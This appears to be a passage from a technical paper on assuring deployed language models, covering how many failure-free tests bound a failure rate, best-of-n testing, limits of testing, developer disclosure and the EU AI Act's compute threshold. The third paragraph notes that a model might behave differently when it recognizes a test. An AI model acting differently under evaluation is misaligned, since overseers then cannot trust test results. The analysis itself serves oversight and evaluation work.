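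The test estimates the failure rate on the prompts it uses. If N tests produce no failure, the failure rate on similar prompts is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. At 100,000 requests a day, a target of one failure a year corresponds to a rate of one in 36.5 million, and showing this takes about 110 million tests without a failure. This is feasible for failures that a program can detect with little compute, but not for those that need human review.

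With best-of-16 on complete answers, an operator can test the selected outputs, or test single draws and multiply the rate by 16 to get an upper bound. Both methods take about 48 million draws to show a rate below one in a million. The single-draw result holds for any scorer. Testing the selected outputs also works for harnesses where multiplying by the number of draws doesn't give a valid bound, such as those that select at every step or revise earlier attempts.

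Testing doesn't prove a bound for prompts unlike those tested. Attackers look for such prompts, and the theorem of Cohen and colleagues suggests that ordinary use will keep producing simple situations without precedent. A model might also behave differently if it recognizes a test. The number of configurations is also a practical problem, because six effort levels, four values of n and two sets of tools make 48 for every version. An operator can reduce this number by blocking any configuration it hasn't tested.

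### Disclosure and compute thresholds

Operators could judge P2 and P3 better if developers disclosed a few facts about training and architecture. For P2, the most useful facts would be the original reference, the total drift from it, the strength of any penalty, the range of the rewards, and how many draws the starting model needs to match one draw from the trained model. For P3, an operator would need to know the opaque serial depth and what forms of reasoning, if any, bypass readable text.

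Sheffield and colleagues ask developers to track and report this depth. Developers can calculate it before training, so it could help them decide whether to train the model at all. But it doesn't help with P2, because ordinary reinforcement learning and distillation don't change it.

Companies currently disclose such facts unevenly. OpenAI has given only a rough ratio of Astra's depth to GPT-4's, and it has not published GPT-4's depth. Microsoft AI's report on MAI-Thinking-1 describes the model's reinforcement learning in much more detail but doesn't give the equivalent n.

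The EU AI Act generally requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training methods, what the model is designed to optimize for, and the compute used. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. Companies that build on the model receive a shorter document, which need not include the optimization target or the compute, so an operator could still lack the facts that P2 depends on.

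The Act also presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Training a network of 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes roughly that many, at the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A compute threshold is convenient because developers can estimate compute before a run begins, but compute is a loose proxy for optimization.

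Training can add a great deal of optimization with very little compute. Suppose a developer puts a 7-billion-parameter model through ten rounds of best-of-4 on 100,000 prompts, with 500-token answers. Generating four million answers takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, and training on the million winners takes about 2.1 × 10¹⁹. The total is 1/200,000 of the Act's threshold, yet ten exact rounds can make an output about a million times as likely. The Act counts fine-tuning and synthetic data generation along with pretraining, but such small amounts rarely change which side of the threshold a model falls on.

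The count also leaves out compute used at run time, which could be substituted for training compute at a steady rate in Jones's experiments with Hex. Conversely, a developer could use 10²⁵ operations for pretraining alone and do no reinforcement learning. The Act would presume that this model poses systemic risk, even though its maximum density ratio relative to the pretrained model is exactly 1.
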